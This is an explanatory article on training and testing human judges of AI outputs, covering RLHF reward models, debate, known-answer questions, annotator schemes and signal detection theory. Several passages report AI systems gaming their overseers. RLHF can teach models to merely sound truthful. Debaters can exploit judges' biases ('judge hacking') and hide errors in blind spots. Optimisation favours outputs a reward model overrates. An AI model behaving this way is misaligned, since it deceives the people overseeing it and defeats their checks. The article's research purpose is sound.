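# Training human judges of AI outputs with feedback on correctness

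## What does a judge of AI outputs do, and what is there to train?

A judge of AI outputs is a person who decides whether something an AI system has produced is correct, or which of two outputs is better. Usually the judge is an annotator, someone whom a company or research group pays to label or rate data. Judges make mistakes, and one way to make them more accurate is to have them practise on questions whose correct answers the organisers already know, called known-answer or gold questions. After each decision, the organisers tell the judge whether it was right. However, people most want human oversight of AI on questions for which nobody has an answer key.

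### How a judgement gets into an AI system

The best-known way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides it into three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's own answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. From these choices, the developers build a reward model, a second model that scores each answer by predicting how people would rate it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

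One of the survey's examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of human ratings. Models were asked who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the annotator preferred the second answer. The label would be the same whether the annotator followed the news and chose on the facts, or didn't and had to go by length, tone and the polite disclaimer.

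The standard reward model uses a formula for paired comparisons that goes back to 1952, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Each answer has a hidden quality score *r*, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, a judge has a 50% chance of picking A, and if A leads by 2 points, the chance is about 88%. Developers see only the judges' choices, so they look for the scores that make those choices most likely. If judges pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one in 70% of comparisons, the fitted scores put the wrong answer about 0.85 points ahead, and the last stage of training then pushes the language model towards confident wrong answers. If the judges instead know the right answer but slip at random 30% of the time, the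 right answer comes out about 0.85 points ahead. Collecting more labels helps when the errors are random, but when judges prefer confident wrong answers, it only makes the developers surer of the wrong score.

Developers know that reward models have flaws, so in the last stage they subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its earlier version. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues point out that optimisation tends to lead to exactly the outputs that the reward model overrates, such as very wordy answers that people dislike. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

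Developers no longer rely only on human ratings. They can have a capable language model compare outputs, which costs far less, though *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes such machine labels as potentially brittle or exploitable. For mathematics and code, they can often use verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a person checks the answer or runs the code. This works only where a program can check the output, and even there it covers a narrow notion of quality. People still do some of the work at the leading companies. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as tasks for the company's crowd workers.

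Judges also work outside training, in evaluation and live review. In evaluation, a judge picks the better of two models' answers to the same prompt, and many such picks are combined into a ranking. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers live review of AI agents that work on their own for long stretches while automated filters look for suspicious actions. The institute expects that a human will need to confirm any disruptive response to a flagged action. That reviewer may not know the code under review, and may see material that is nearly all harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare case that matters.

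### Judging what one does not know

An answer that names a president is easy to judge. UK AISI gives a harder case, in which a model writes code and the judges cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not evaluate unaided. For example, a second AI system might help those judges look for the bug. The expertise gap is the difference between what the AI system or expert knows and what the judge knows. The gap is wide when a judge who knows no medicine or law must decide whether an injury amounts to malpractice.

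In debate, two experts or AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides between them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates this with a choice of holiday. One side argues for Alaska because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. In consultancy, which serves as a comparison, the judge questions a single expert who may be arguing for the wrong answer. In the holiday example, the traveller would be able to talk only to an adviser assigned to argue for Bali.

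Proponents of debate hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that survives. If so, the judge does not need to know the subject, but does need to follow an argument they could not have come up with, judge whether it is consistent, check it against the available facts, and correct for a bias when someone points it out. Irving and Askell distinguished this ability from knowledge. They noted that expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, while skill at weighing arguments might. If judges can be trained in anything general, it is probably this skill.

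### Four ways to get better judgements

Organisers who want better judgements can select better people, train the people they have, pay for accuracy, or change the task. Real projects mix these, and then it becomes hard to say what did the work. Take ten judges, five of whom are right 60% of the time and five 80%. The average is 70%. Dismiss the weaker five after a test and the average rises to 80%, though nobody has learned anything. A bonus for correct answers may make judges read more slowly for as long as the bonus lasts. (Rank can stand in for money: Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour and put them on a leaderboard.)

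Changing the task can greatly affect how well people judge. In an informal trial at OpenAI, two experts debated a point of theoretical computer science before a layperson who had little chance to speak. The layperson misunderstood the question and chose the dishonest debater, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. For a second debate, Irving and Askell let the judge interrupt and ask questions throughout. This time every judge identified the honest debater, including those who only read the transcript afterwards. Two informal debates on different questions are weak evidence, but Irving and Askell had changed the rules between them without training anyone. UK AISI lists other changes to the task that nobody has properly worked out yet, such as pooling several judges' ratings, giving judges more time, or letting them query the model whose answer they are rating.

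Training a judge means getting the same person to do the same task better for the same pay. It comes in two kinds. Feedback on correctness, which psychologists call outcome feedback, tells judges after a decision whether they were right, but not why. Explanatory feedback also tells them which evidence should have decided the case and how. Suppose a judge chooses the wrong answer because one debater cut a quotation short. Feedback on correctness would tell the judge that the right answer was B. Explanatory feedback would add that the person quoted took the claim back in the next sentence. Explanatory feedback requires someone who understands the case, whereas feedback on correctness requires only an answer key, so organisers can give it for thousands of decisions. However, judges who receive only feedback on correctness have to guess what to learn from it, and may guess wrong.

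Both kinds need known answers. In 2019, Irving and Askell wanted debate for problems with no other source of truth, because developers who had one would train the AI on it directly. Developers now do this in mathematics and code, using verifiable rewards from answer checkers. So judges are easiest to train in the domains where they are least needed.

To get around this problem, Irving and Askell proposed starting in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. Success can then be measured, but the approach depends on whether the skill transfers to questions without known answers, and measuring that transfer runs into the same problem. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) sketches a form of debate that would tolerate wrong human answers on a small fraction of questions. Commenting on it, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure that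 fraction when many of the questions have no ground truth. The replies offered two partial solutions. One could sometimes use larger teams, more expertise and more time to get a better answer to compare against. Or one could raise the tolerated fraction until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly, though this sets the fraction by what is competitive and leaves open whether it is safe.

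### Where the question came from

In a 2019 paper, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, called for social scientists to join a field that consisted mostly of machine-learning researchers. They argued that methods such as debate depend on assumptions about people that only experiments on people can test. Because language models could not yet hold a real debate, Irving and Askell suggested putting humans in all the roles.

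Several of their questions concern the judge. One is how well a person picked at random judges without training. Debaters learn whatever wins, so a judge who falls for fallacies would teach the AI to use them. Another is how to tell good judges from bad. They considered comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people with more time, and warned that subject expertise may be the wrong filter, because expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They also asked whether people can learn to judge better, and listed peer review, debiasing, formal training in mapping out arguments, tournaments and plain practice, without taking a view on which works best. Finally, they asked whether the ability generalises across domains. If it doesn't, they wrote, there is little reason to trust debate on new questions from highly capable systems.

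Irving and Askell took forecasting as their model. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateur "superforecasters" who, for years, predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Their skill came from particular methods of thought and improved with practice. Among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still helped one to two years later. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges". The analogy is encouraging about people's abilities but less so about the feedback available to them. A forecaster eventually learns what happened, whereas someone judging, say, a novel research plan may never learn whether they were right, or may learn only after the decision has done harm.

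Irving and Askell thought debate would amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. Honest debaters make a strong judge stronger by supplying missing reasoning and exposing biases. With a weak judge, debaters learn to exploit the biases, and the result may be worse than no debate at all. This implies a minimum level of judge ability, above which debate works and below which it fails, which they called threshold behaviour. They cautioned that this was "only intuition", that the range between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, and that the minimum could differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many. If they are roughly right, though, training that modestly improves a judge just below the minimum would turn debate from harmful to useful.

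At a New Orleans workshop in December 2023, Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic presented a concrete plan that included judge training. In Bowman (2023), *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, two AI debaters with more information or skill than the judge argue before a human who must choose between two answers. The debaters learn from the judge's final confidence. If the judge ends at 75% for A, debater A gets a small reward and debater B a small penalty. The judge learns from feedback on whether the answers were correct "in a training domain", then moves on to harder domains where answers are difficult to check. Judges should stay at 50-50 when neither side has made a complete case, even if one side argued much better. Bowman was willing to leave many debates unresolved as long as judges chose the correct answer in the rest.

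He also asked whether human judges have important blind spots that training cannot remove, meaning kinds of argument on which their error rate stays high however often someone corrects them. An audience member added that one of the two debaters always argues for a wrong answer, so training might produce debaters that hide their errors in those blind spots. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for AI systems learning to exploit people's beliefs and biases in this way.

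Human judges can have a low average error rate and still be unreliable on the questions that AI systems put to them. Suppose people get one in a thousand of their usual questions wrong. Irving observed that the questions that reach the human in a debate between trained AI systems may be very different from the usual ones, and could all be of the kind that people get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, their remaining mistakes would mostly be the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.

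Bowman replied that the plan might need only a small group of very heavily trained judges, since he meant debate as a tool for verifying safety, not for public use. He suspected that a careful judge who keeps losing to the same fallacy, and keeps having it pointed out, will eventually stop falling for it. If some flaws persist despite such training, he said, "none of this works", and science and democracy are probably in trouble as well. He offered this as a guess and thought the existing evidence was poor. But the training he describes goes beyond his plan, which only tells judges whether they were right. Pointing out a fallacy is explanatory feedback, and someone has to spot the fallacy before they can give it.

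## How are annotators trained and tested with known answers?

Most schemes for training annotators follow the same steps. Organisers write guidelines, hand out practice items with answers, and set an entry test. Once work begins, they mix known-answer questions into the live items, have someone review disputed labels, and remove or promote annotators based on their scores. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one such scheme in unusual detail in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. They hired film-makers, motion designers and game artists to find and correct mistakes in AI-drafted video captions.

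### From guidelines to promotion

The team first spent a year working with more than 100 professionals to write a specification of over 200 visual terms, each with a definition, example videos and rules for hard cases. For example, "bird's-eye view" means that the camera points straight down, not just that it is high up. Without such a rule, two annotators could label the same rooftop shot differently and neither would be wrong. The guidelines have to come before the answer key because they determine which answers are correct.

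Applicants study this material and then take multiple-choice exams covering more than 150 videos. Most professionals score 80–90% within two or three exams, but the pass mark is 90%, and the team drops anyone who hasn't reached it in a section after three attempts. Of about 600 applicants, around 30 got above 90%. (The paper's counts don't quite agree: it puts the number who passed screening at roughly 50 in one place and roughly 100 in another.)

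The successful applicants then practise labelling, with pay, and the team encourages them to object when they think an official answer is wrong. After more than 300 videos with a good record, an annotator can move up to captions, starting with 100 that Cen and colleagues wrote and checked themselves. The annotator corrects the model's draft and then compares the correction with an expert's, which gives explanatory feedback by showing what the expert noticed. A new annotator typically needs 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to score at least 90% on exams made up of items kept out of the practice material. Cen and colleagues call this training their largest single cost and the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos.

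During live work, a reviewer promoted from the best annotators checks every caption. Annotators can appeal to the managers, who also audit reviewers at random. An annotator earns $30 for a set of ten videos, loses $5 to $15 if accuracy on any task falls to 70% or lower, and gains $5 if every task reaches 90%. A reviewer's pay for the same set rises from $15 to as much as $35 as the annotator's accuracy falls. The appeals and audits matter because this pay scheme rewards reviewers for inventing errors as well as finding them.

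Cen and colleagues tested whether the second check helped. They trained a model on the annotators' corrections, either as first written or after review, and measured how often it could tell good captions from the faulty drafts. Guessing would be right half the time. The model was right 73.1% of the time when trained on unreviewed corrections and 89.8% when trained on reviewed ones. The test captions came from the same reviewed process, though, so part of the gain may reflect closer conformity to the team's own rules.

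### What practice items teach

A company that hires strangers by the thousand for tiny tasks cannot review all their work, as a team with twenty captioners can, so it relies more on hidden questions with known answers. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes how CrowdFlower, which managed such work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, did this. Workers labeled product search results. A result was "Matching" if it was what the shopper most likely wanted and "Not Matching" if it was only related, such as a phone case for someone who had typed "iphone". Two rarer labels covered spam and results unrelated to the query.

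Each worker had to complete 20 known-answer items before earning anything, and then saw five more known-answer items for every 20 live items. Workers who made a mistake saw a message with the right answer and the reason for it. Those with poor accuracy were warned and then blocked.

Le and colleagues suspected that the training also unintentionally taught workers how often each answer was correct. They ran five versions of the task at once, randomly assigned 255 workers among them, and varied the share of "Not Matching" answers in the training items from 8% to 84%. In the test items, the share was 82.67% for everyone.

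| "Not Matching" share of training items | 8% | 23.3% | 47.3% | 56% | 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who passed training | 19 of 26 | 18 of 25 | 25 of 27 | 37 of 50 | 17 of 21 |
| Average accuracy on test items | 69.0% | 70.8% | 74.9% | 76.3% | 79.0% |
| "Not Matching" items that workers caught | 70.4% | 71.4% | 77.4% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| "Not Matching" labels that were right | 90.9% | 89.5% | 93.0% | 91.7% | 91.5% |

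A worker who clicked "Not Matching" every time would have scored 82.67%, better than the average in any group, so the 84% group's higher average accuracy doesn't show that it learned most. The last two rows imply that workers in the 84% group put that label on roughly 37% of the results that deserved a different one, against roughly 28% in the 47.3% group. They caught more "Not Matching" results partly because they gave the label more freely. Their threshold, the amount of evidence a judge needs before calling an output wrong, had dropped. Their sensitivity, a judge's ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones regardless of any leaning toward one label, may not have improved.

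Le and colleagues saw the damage when they combined five workers' labels for each result by majority vote. Members of the 84% group were individually more accurate, but their majority votes were right only 85% of the time, compared with 87.67% for the 47.3% group. Voting added almost 13 points to the 47.3% group's average accuracy and only 6 to the 84% group's. Voting corrects fewer errors when workers lean the same way, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

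The exact sizes are uncertain because the groups had between 21 and 50 workers in training, the paper gives no significance tests, and the share of off-topic items changed along with the rest. Some workers had also done earlier versions of the job in which about 80% of results matched. Still, the same problem can easily arise when people judge AI outputs. Organisers tend to collect instructive failures for practice, and judges who practise on mostly wrong outputs will expect errors in live work that is mostly right.

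Known-answer items are also hard to keep in supply, since people who keep returning to a task come to remember them, and experts are expensive. In *Programmatic Gold* (2011), Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues, also writing about CrowdFlower, proposed generating the questions with software. They started from items whose answers they already trusted, looked at the mistakes workers commonly made, and had a program alter the items so that each contained a known error. Because the inserted error is known, the program can also tell the worker what to look for next time. They reported less manual work and better results. An organiser could do the same with AI outputs, for example by changing a date in a checked summary. Explaining a mistake to a worker then takes almost as little effort as marking the answer right or wrong, but only for errors that someone has thought of.

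Workers can be told which questions have known answers. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* covers tasks such as drawing a box around every object in a picture, where some pictures need far more work than others and a hurried worker can save time by skipping objects. Openly showing workers the known answers improved the accuracy of the boxes by 7% over the baseline. However, a question that workers recognise as a test no longer measures how hard they try on the rest. CrowdFlower compromised by making its known-answer questions look like ordinary work until a worker got one wrong.

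For harder tasks, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues compared several kinds of practice in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2016). Their workers had to answer difficult questions by searching the web, which takes strategy as well as care. One group had no training. Each of the other groups either solved practice questions without feedback, solved them and then saw an expert's solution, read expert solutions without trying first, or checked other workers' solutions. Reading expert solutions gave the best results on nearly every measure. In a second experiment, checking other workers' solutions worked better than reading expert ones when the researchers filtered out short worker solutions.

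This helps organisers who have no expert available. A long solution usually lays out its steps, so a checker can learn how someone searched even if the answer is wrong. The result gives less support to feedback on correctness, since neither of the best methods involved telling workers whether they had been right. However, Doroudi and colleagues measured how well people went on to solve questions, while a judge of AI outputs has to find the faults in someone else's answer. Checking other people's work may be even better practice for that, but the experiment did not test it.

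### What a score of 18 out of 20 is worth

Suppose a judge gets 18 of 20 test questions right. The score is 90%, but with so few questions luck plays a large part. A standard way to allow for it is the Wilson interval, which collects all the true accuracies that would make the observed score unsurprising. With *p* for the score, *n* for the number of questions and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is:

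$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 70% to about 97%, so the judge might get anywhere from about 3% to 30% of items wrong. With 180 right out of 200, the interval shrinks to between 85% and 93%. At CrowdFlower's rate of five known-answer items for every 20 live ones, a judge would have to label 800 live items to answer 200 test questions.

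Suppose the pass mark is 18 out of 20. A judge whose true accuracy is 90% will fail about a third of the time. A judge with 70% accuracy has about a 3.5% chance of passing, which rises to about 10% with three attempts on fresh questions. If most applicants are weak, a fair number of those who pass will be weak too. Organisers can raise the pass mark or lengthen the test. They can also keep testing during live work, which also catches people who tried hard only on the entry test.

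All this assumes that the test questions resemble the work and that the answer key is right. A longer test narrows the interval but won't correct a biased choice of questions or a mistake in the key.

### Learning or selection?

Researchers can also raise accuracy without teaching judges or dismissing weak ones, by weighting each judge's answers according to that judge's errors on known-answer questions. Le and colleagues cite an experiment on sorting films by rating in which this weighting alone raised the accuracy of the combined labels from 95% to 99.8%.

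Chance can also make training look effective when it isn't. If 100 judges all have a true accuracy of exactly 80% and take a 20-question test with a pass mark of 18, about 21 will pass, with an average score of 92%, and the 79 who fail will average 77%. If those 79 then take a useless course and are tested again, they will average 80%, so the course will appear to have raised their accuracy by three points. Meanwhile, the 21 who passed will fall back to 80% in live work and seem to have grown careless. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any scheme that retrains only the people who fail.

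Cen and colleagues have better evidence of learning than most, because their annotators typically needed months of practice before reaching 90% on the held-out exams. A few non-professionals also reached a professional level after more than three months, including some of the paper's authors, who came from computer vision. But the team selected annotators strictly before training, removed those who fell short, and had no comparison group that was trained differently. Some motivated people can evidently learn this skill. The scheme was not designed to measure how many of the 600 applicants could have done so, or how much of the progress came from feedback and how much from practice alone.

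To separate these effects, the organisers can test all the recruits, then assign them at random to two groups. Both groups do the same practice items for the same time and pay, but only one gets feedback. Everyone then takes a second, equally difficult test with new questions, and the organisers remove nobody until it is over. Suppose both groups start at 70%, and the group with feedback ends at 78% and the other at 74%. Feedback accounts for four points of the first group's gain, and practice or familiarity with the test accounts for the other four. If the organisers then dismiss the weakest judges from the feedback group and its average rises to 84%, those six extra points come from selection.

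The analysis should include dropouts as far as possible. If feedback leads weak judges to quit, their group's average score will rise even if nobody's judgment has improved. Le and colleagues assigned workers to their five versions at random, but only people who passed the training went on to the test items, and the pass rate ranged from 72% to 93%. Part of the difference between the groups could therefore reflect who was left in each.

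### Agreement is not correctness

When organisers have no answer key, they often check whether annotators agree with each other. Le and colleagues note that annotators may agree because the label is correct, but also because they share a cultural bias, read an ambiguous question the same way, or copy from each other.

Judges can agree more often without being more accurate. If two judges are each right on 70% of two-way choices and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 58% of questions, because both will be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. If a shared misconception makes them both wrong on the same 30% of questions, they will agree every time. A majority vote of five judges at 70% is right about 84% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time if they all share the misconception.

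OpenAI's early work on RLHF relied heavily on measuring annotators' agreement with researchers. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors choose the better of two summaries, compared their choices with the researchers' own, and used disagreements to improve the labels. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes hiring about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants labelled sensitive material and ranked model outputs, and the team looked for about 75% agreement with its own labels on each task. It also scored applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts.

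Both projects therefore used researchers' opinions as the closest thing they had to known answers. That is reasonable if the aim is to find people who will apply the researchers' standards, but it will not reveal what the researchers overlook. A contractor who notices an invented fact that the researchers missed will score lower for it. The InstructGPT screening also did not produce a group that agreed more often. The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group who had not taken the screening test.

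Annotators sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, imagines a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because anyone who followed it would apply too late. Averaging the two marks would hide that nobody had decided what the chatbot was for. If the guidelines mentioned only factual accuracy, both reviewers would agree to pass the answer, even though it omits the deadline. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on long AI-written texts. More than half of the papers did not report whether their reviewers agreed, and less than a third explained how they had settled disagreements.

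Shared training, like a shared misconception, can skew annotators' ratings in the same direction. Cen and colleagues had their best annotators rate several sets of captions from one to five. The team's own finished captions scored a perfect 5.0 in every category, while captions by untrained crowd workers scored 3.2 overall. The crowd workers made plain mistakes, such as describing an ordinary building as a circular tower because a fisheye lens had bent its lines. But people trained on the team's rules were likely to give top marks to captions that follow those rules.

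### Rating for a living

Commercial rating is done on a much larger scale than these research projects. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors summarise what the user wanted and score several replies from one to seven, with instructions that favour restrained language and fewer emojis. Much of this work can't have an answer key because a reply has no true score, so reviewers can only check a rater's work against the guidelines and other raters' work.

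In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) described contractors who review other contractors' work. Some projects involve more than 10,000 people. The reviewers look for signs that a rater has used AI, such as repetitive wording or very quick work. One contractor said using AI is pretty much the only thing that gets people removed at once. An internal document includes the instruction "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI," on the grounds that people who know the signs can hide them. Known-answer questions present the same problem, because an explanation that helps an honest annotator improve also helps a dishonest one avoid detection.

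Covert AI use also makes agreement among raters a less reliable check. Ten raters who paste the same question into the same chatbot will tend to agree, and will share its mistakes.

One contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst, and doubted it mattered because hundreds of others were also rating. Known-answer questions catch this well. Someone guessing between two options has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting 18 or more out of 20 right. But the questions have to appear throughout the live work, since anyone who plans to guess can try hard on the entry test.

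Pay affects how much time people spend on each judgement. Le and colleagues paid 20 cents for 25 search results, which they considered very high for Mechanical Turk and likely to attract opportunists. At less than a cent per result, workers who take longer over each one earn less per hour. Cen and colleagues report about 15 minutes of annotation per video, so their base rate of $30 for ten videos comes to about $12 an hour. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions pay above $50 an hour on some assignments. Better pay may lead to more careful reading, but it also attracts different applicants, so if accuracy rises after a pay rise, it is again unclear how much is due to learning and how much to selection.

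Companies don't always use the expertise they recruit. Mercor, which supplies raters for ChatGPT work, told Cox it hires experts "for their expertise and judgement". A journalist interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* checks AI-generated videos for glitches and inappropriate content, and feels he isn't using his journalistic skills at all.

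Long training also makes sense only if the trained people stay. GlobalLogic is a contractor whose staff rate answers from Google's AI. According to a Slashdot summary of reporting by WIRED in September 2025, internal documents suggested that the company was using these ratings to train an automatic rater that would replace the staff. Two workers had filed complaints with the US National Labor Relations Board alleging unfair dismissal, one of them after raising pay transparency. An employer that expects to replace its raters within a year or two has little reason to spend three months training each of them.

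## What can a person learn from being told "right" or "wrong"?

How much practice a judge needs depends on how much they can learn from each question. A judge who is told only whether an answer was right or wrong has to guess which evidence should have decided the case, and learning this way can take hundreds of questions.

### One bit per question

In information theory, one bit is the amount of information that answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A mark of "right" or "wrong" on a two-choice question therefore gives a judge at most one bit, and less if the judge could have predicted it. A judge who knows they are right 90% of the time gets about 0.47 bits per question on average, because most marks only confirm what they expected.

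Suppose an AI system summarises a drug trial. The summary is long and confident, cites three papers and gets the dose wrong. A judge who approved it is told "wrong", and might decide to distrust long summaries, distrust confident ones, look up the citations, or check the dose. Being told "right" can also mislead. A judge who rejected the summary because of its tone is told "right", and will probably reject the next confident summary too.

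A judge choosing among 1,000 possible rules for spotting wrong outputs needs about ten bits to pick out the best one. That means at least ten questions, even if the best rule never fails. Few rules are that good. If the best rule gives the right verdict 60% of the time and the others do no better than chance, each mark carries at most about 0.03 bits about which rule is best:

$$1 + 0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.03$$

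Even a judge with perfect memory and logic would then need roughly 340 questions to learn the rule, which someone who already knew it could explain in a sentence.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory puts numbers on a judge's sensitivity and threshold. It assumes that each output leaves the judge with an impression of how wrong it looks, which can be written as a number. Incorrect outputs get higher numbers on average, but the two groups overlap. In the standard version, each group forms a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the distance between the two averages is the judge's sensitivity, *d′*. The judge calls an output wrong when the impression exceeds a threshold *c*, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If half the outputs are incorrect, the judge's accuracy is:

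$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}+c\right)+\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right)\right]$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. The term with +*c* gives the share of correct outputs the judge accepts, and the term with −*c* gives the share of incorrect outputs the judge rejects.

| | Threshold one unit too high | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, *d′* = 0.5 | 56% | 60% |
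| Incorrect outputs caught, *d′* = 0.5 | 23% | 60% |
| Accuracy, *d′* = 2 | 74% | 84% |
| Incorrect outputs caught, *d′* = 2 | 50% | 84% |

Feedback that moves only the threshold can't raise the weaker judge's accuracy above 60%, because no threshold does better. The four-point gain comes with a large change in behaviour. The judge now catches 60% of incorrect outputs instead of 23%, but also rejects 40% of correct ones instead of 11%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

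Feedback can correct a misplaced threshold quickly because most of the mistakes are of one kind. Over 40 questions, half of them with incorrect outputs, the weaker judge with the high threshold will make about 18 mistakes, and around 15 of those will be incorrect outputs that the judge passed. Anyone who keeps a tally will notice the imbalance. Once the threshold is in the middle, the judge will make about eight mistakes of each kind, and the tally will give no reason to move the threshold again.

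The results from the workers Le and colleagues trained to judge search results are consistent with this. Calculated from group averages, sensitivity was about 1.3 both for workers whose practice items were 47.3% "Not Matching" and for those whose items were 84% "Not Matching", so the groups differed only in their threshold.

The best threshold also depends on how common incorrect outputs are. If a share *q* of outputs is incorrect, it lies at:

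$$c^* = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)}{d'}$$

When *q* is one half, this is zero, the midpoint. Now suppose only 10% of outputs are incorrect, which is closer to much real work. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.5, the best threshold is 4.4 units above the midpoint, so high that the judge would approve practically everything and score 90%. Even the judge with a sensitivity of 2 would do best by catching only 46% of the incorrect outputs, for a score of 93%. So organisers who reward accuracy on a realistic mix of outputs may teach weak judges to approve everything. They can avoid this by penalising a missed error more heavily than a false alarm. If the penalty is nine times as large, the best threshold in this example returns to the midpoint.

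To raise the ceiling itself, a judge has to become more sensitive. One way is to find a new cue, a visible feature that tends to go with right or wrong answers. If the new cue is independent of what the judge already uses, and the judge gives each its proper weight, the combined sensitivity is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two sensitivities. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 who learns to use a cue that would give a sensitivity of 1 on its own reaches √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.1, and the ceiling rises from 60% to 71%.

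Judges can also become more sensitive by being more consistent in how they use the cues they already have. A judge who weighs the same evidence differently from one day to the next adds noise to every impression. If that noise is as large as the spread already in the evidence, a sensitivity of 2 drops to 1.4 and the best possible accuracy falls from 84% to 76%.

There is good evidence that inconsistency makes people's judgments less accurate. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each clinician's verdicts and tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, although they only applied the clinicians' own weights the same way each time.

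### Finding the cues

Psychologists use experiments on multiple-cue probability learning to study how people find cues. A participant sees several cues, predicts an outcome, and then learns what the outcome was. The cues are right only some of the time. *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) compared ordinary outcome feedback with other kinds in a simple version with two-valued cues and outcomes.

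Unreliable cues are hard to learn when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". Suppose one cue points to the right answer 80% of the time and an unrelated cue does so 60% of the time. Over ten questions, there is more than a one in five chance that the weaker cue will do at least as well as the stronger one. Over 100 questions, the chance falls to about one in a thousand, but a judge benefits from this only by keeping track of both cues throughout. A judge who always follows the stronger cue will still be told "wrong" on one question in five, and may abandon it for something worse.

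The alternative is cognitive feedback, which covers the cues and how people use them. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, by Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, builds on a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor that split cognitive feedback into the three components named in the paper's title. For a judge of AI outputs, task information might be that answers with an untraceable reference were wrong 90% of the time, while long answers were wrong no more often than short ones. Cognitive information describes the judge's own habits, for instance that they rejected 70% of long answers. Functional validity information describes how the judge's verdicts relate to the truth, for instance that they matched the answer key 62% of the time.

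The 1989 review concluded that task information is probably the component that helps. This makes sense, because task information gives people the relation between cues and truth, which they would otherwise have to estimate from hundreds of marks. Functional validity information on its own gives them much less to learn from. For example, when Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but didn't show what he should look at instead. He still felt strongly that he knew how each candidate would turn out.

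Task information doesn't always need an expert who can explain every case. An organisation with several thousand questions whose answers are known could record which outputs contain a reference that can't be traced, or a number that isn't in the source, and count how often each kind was wrong. Someone still has to think of features worth counting, and experts can help with that even if they can't explain how they make their judgments. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first say how. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified the signs, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers later used these findings to create a training programme for new nurses.

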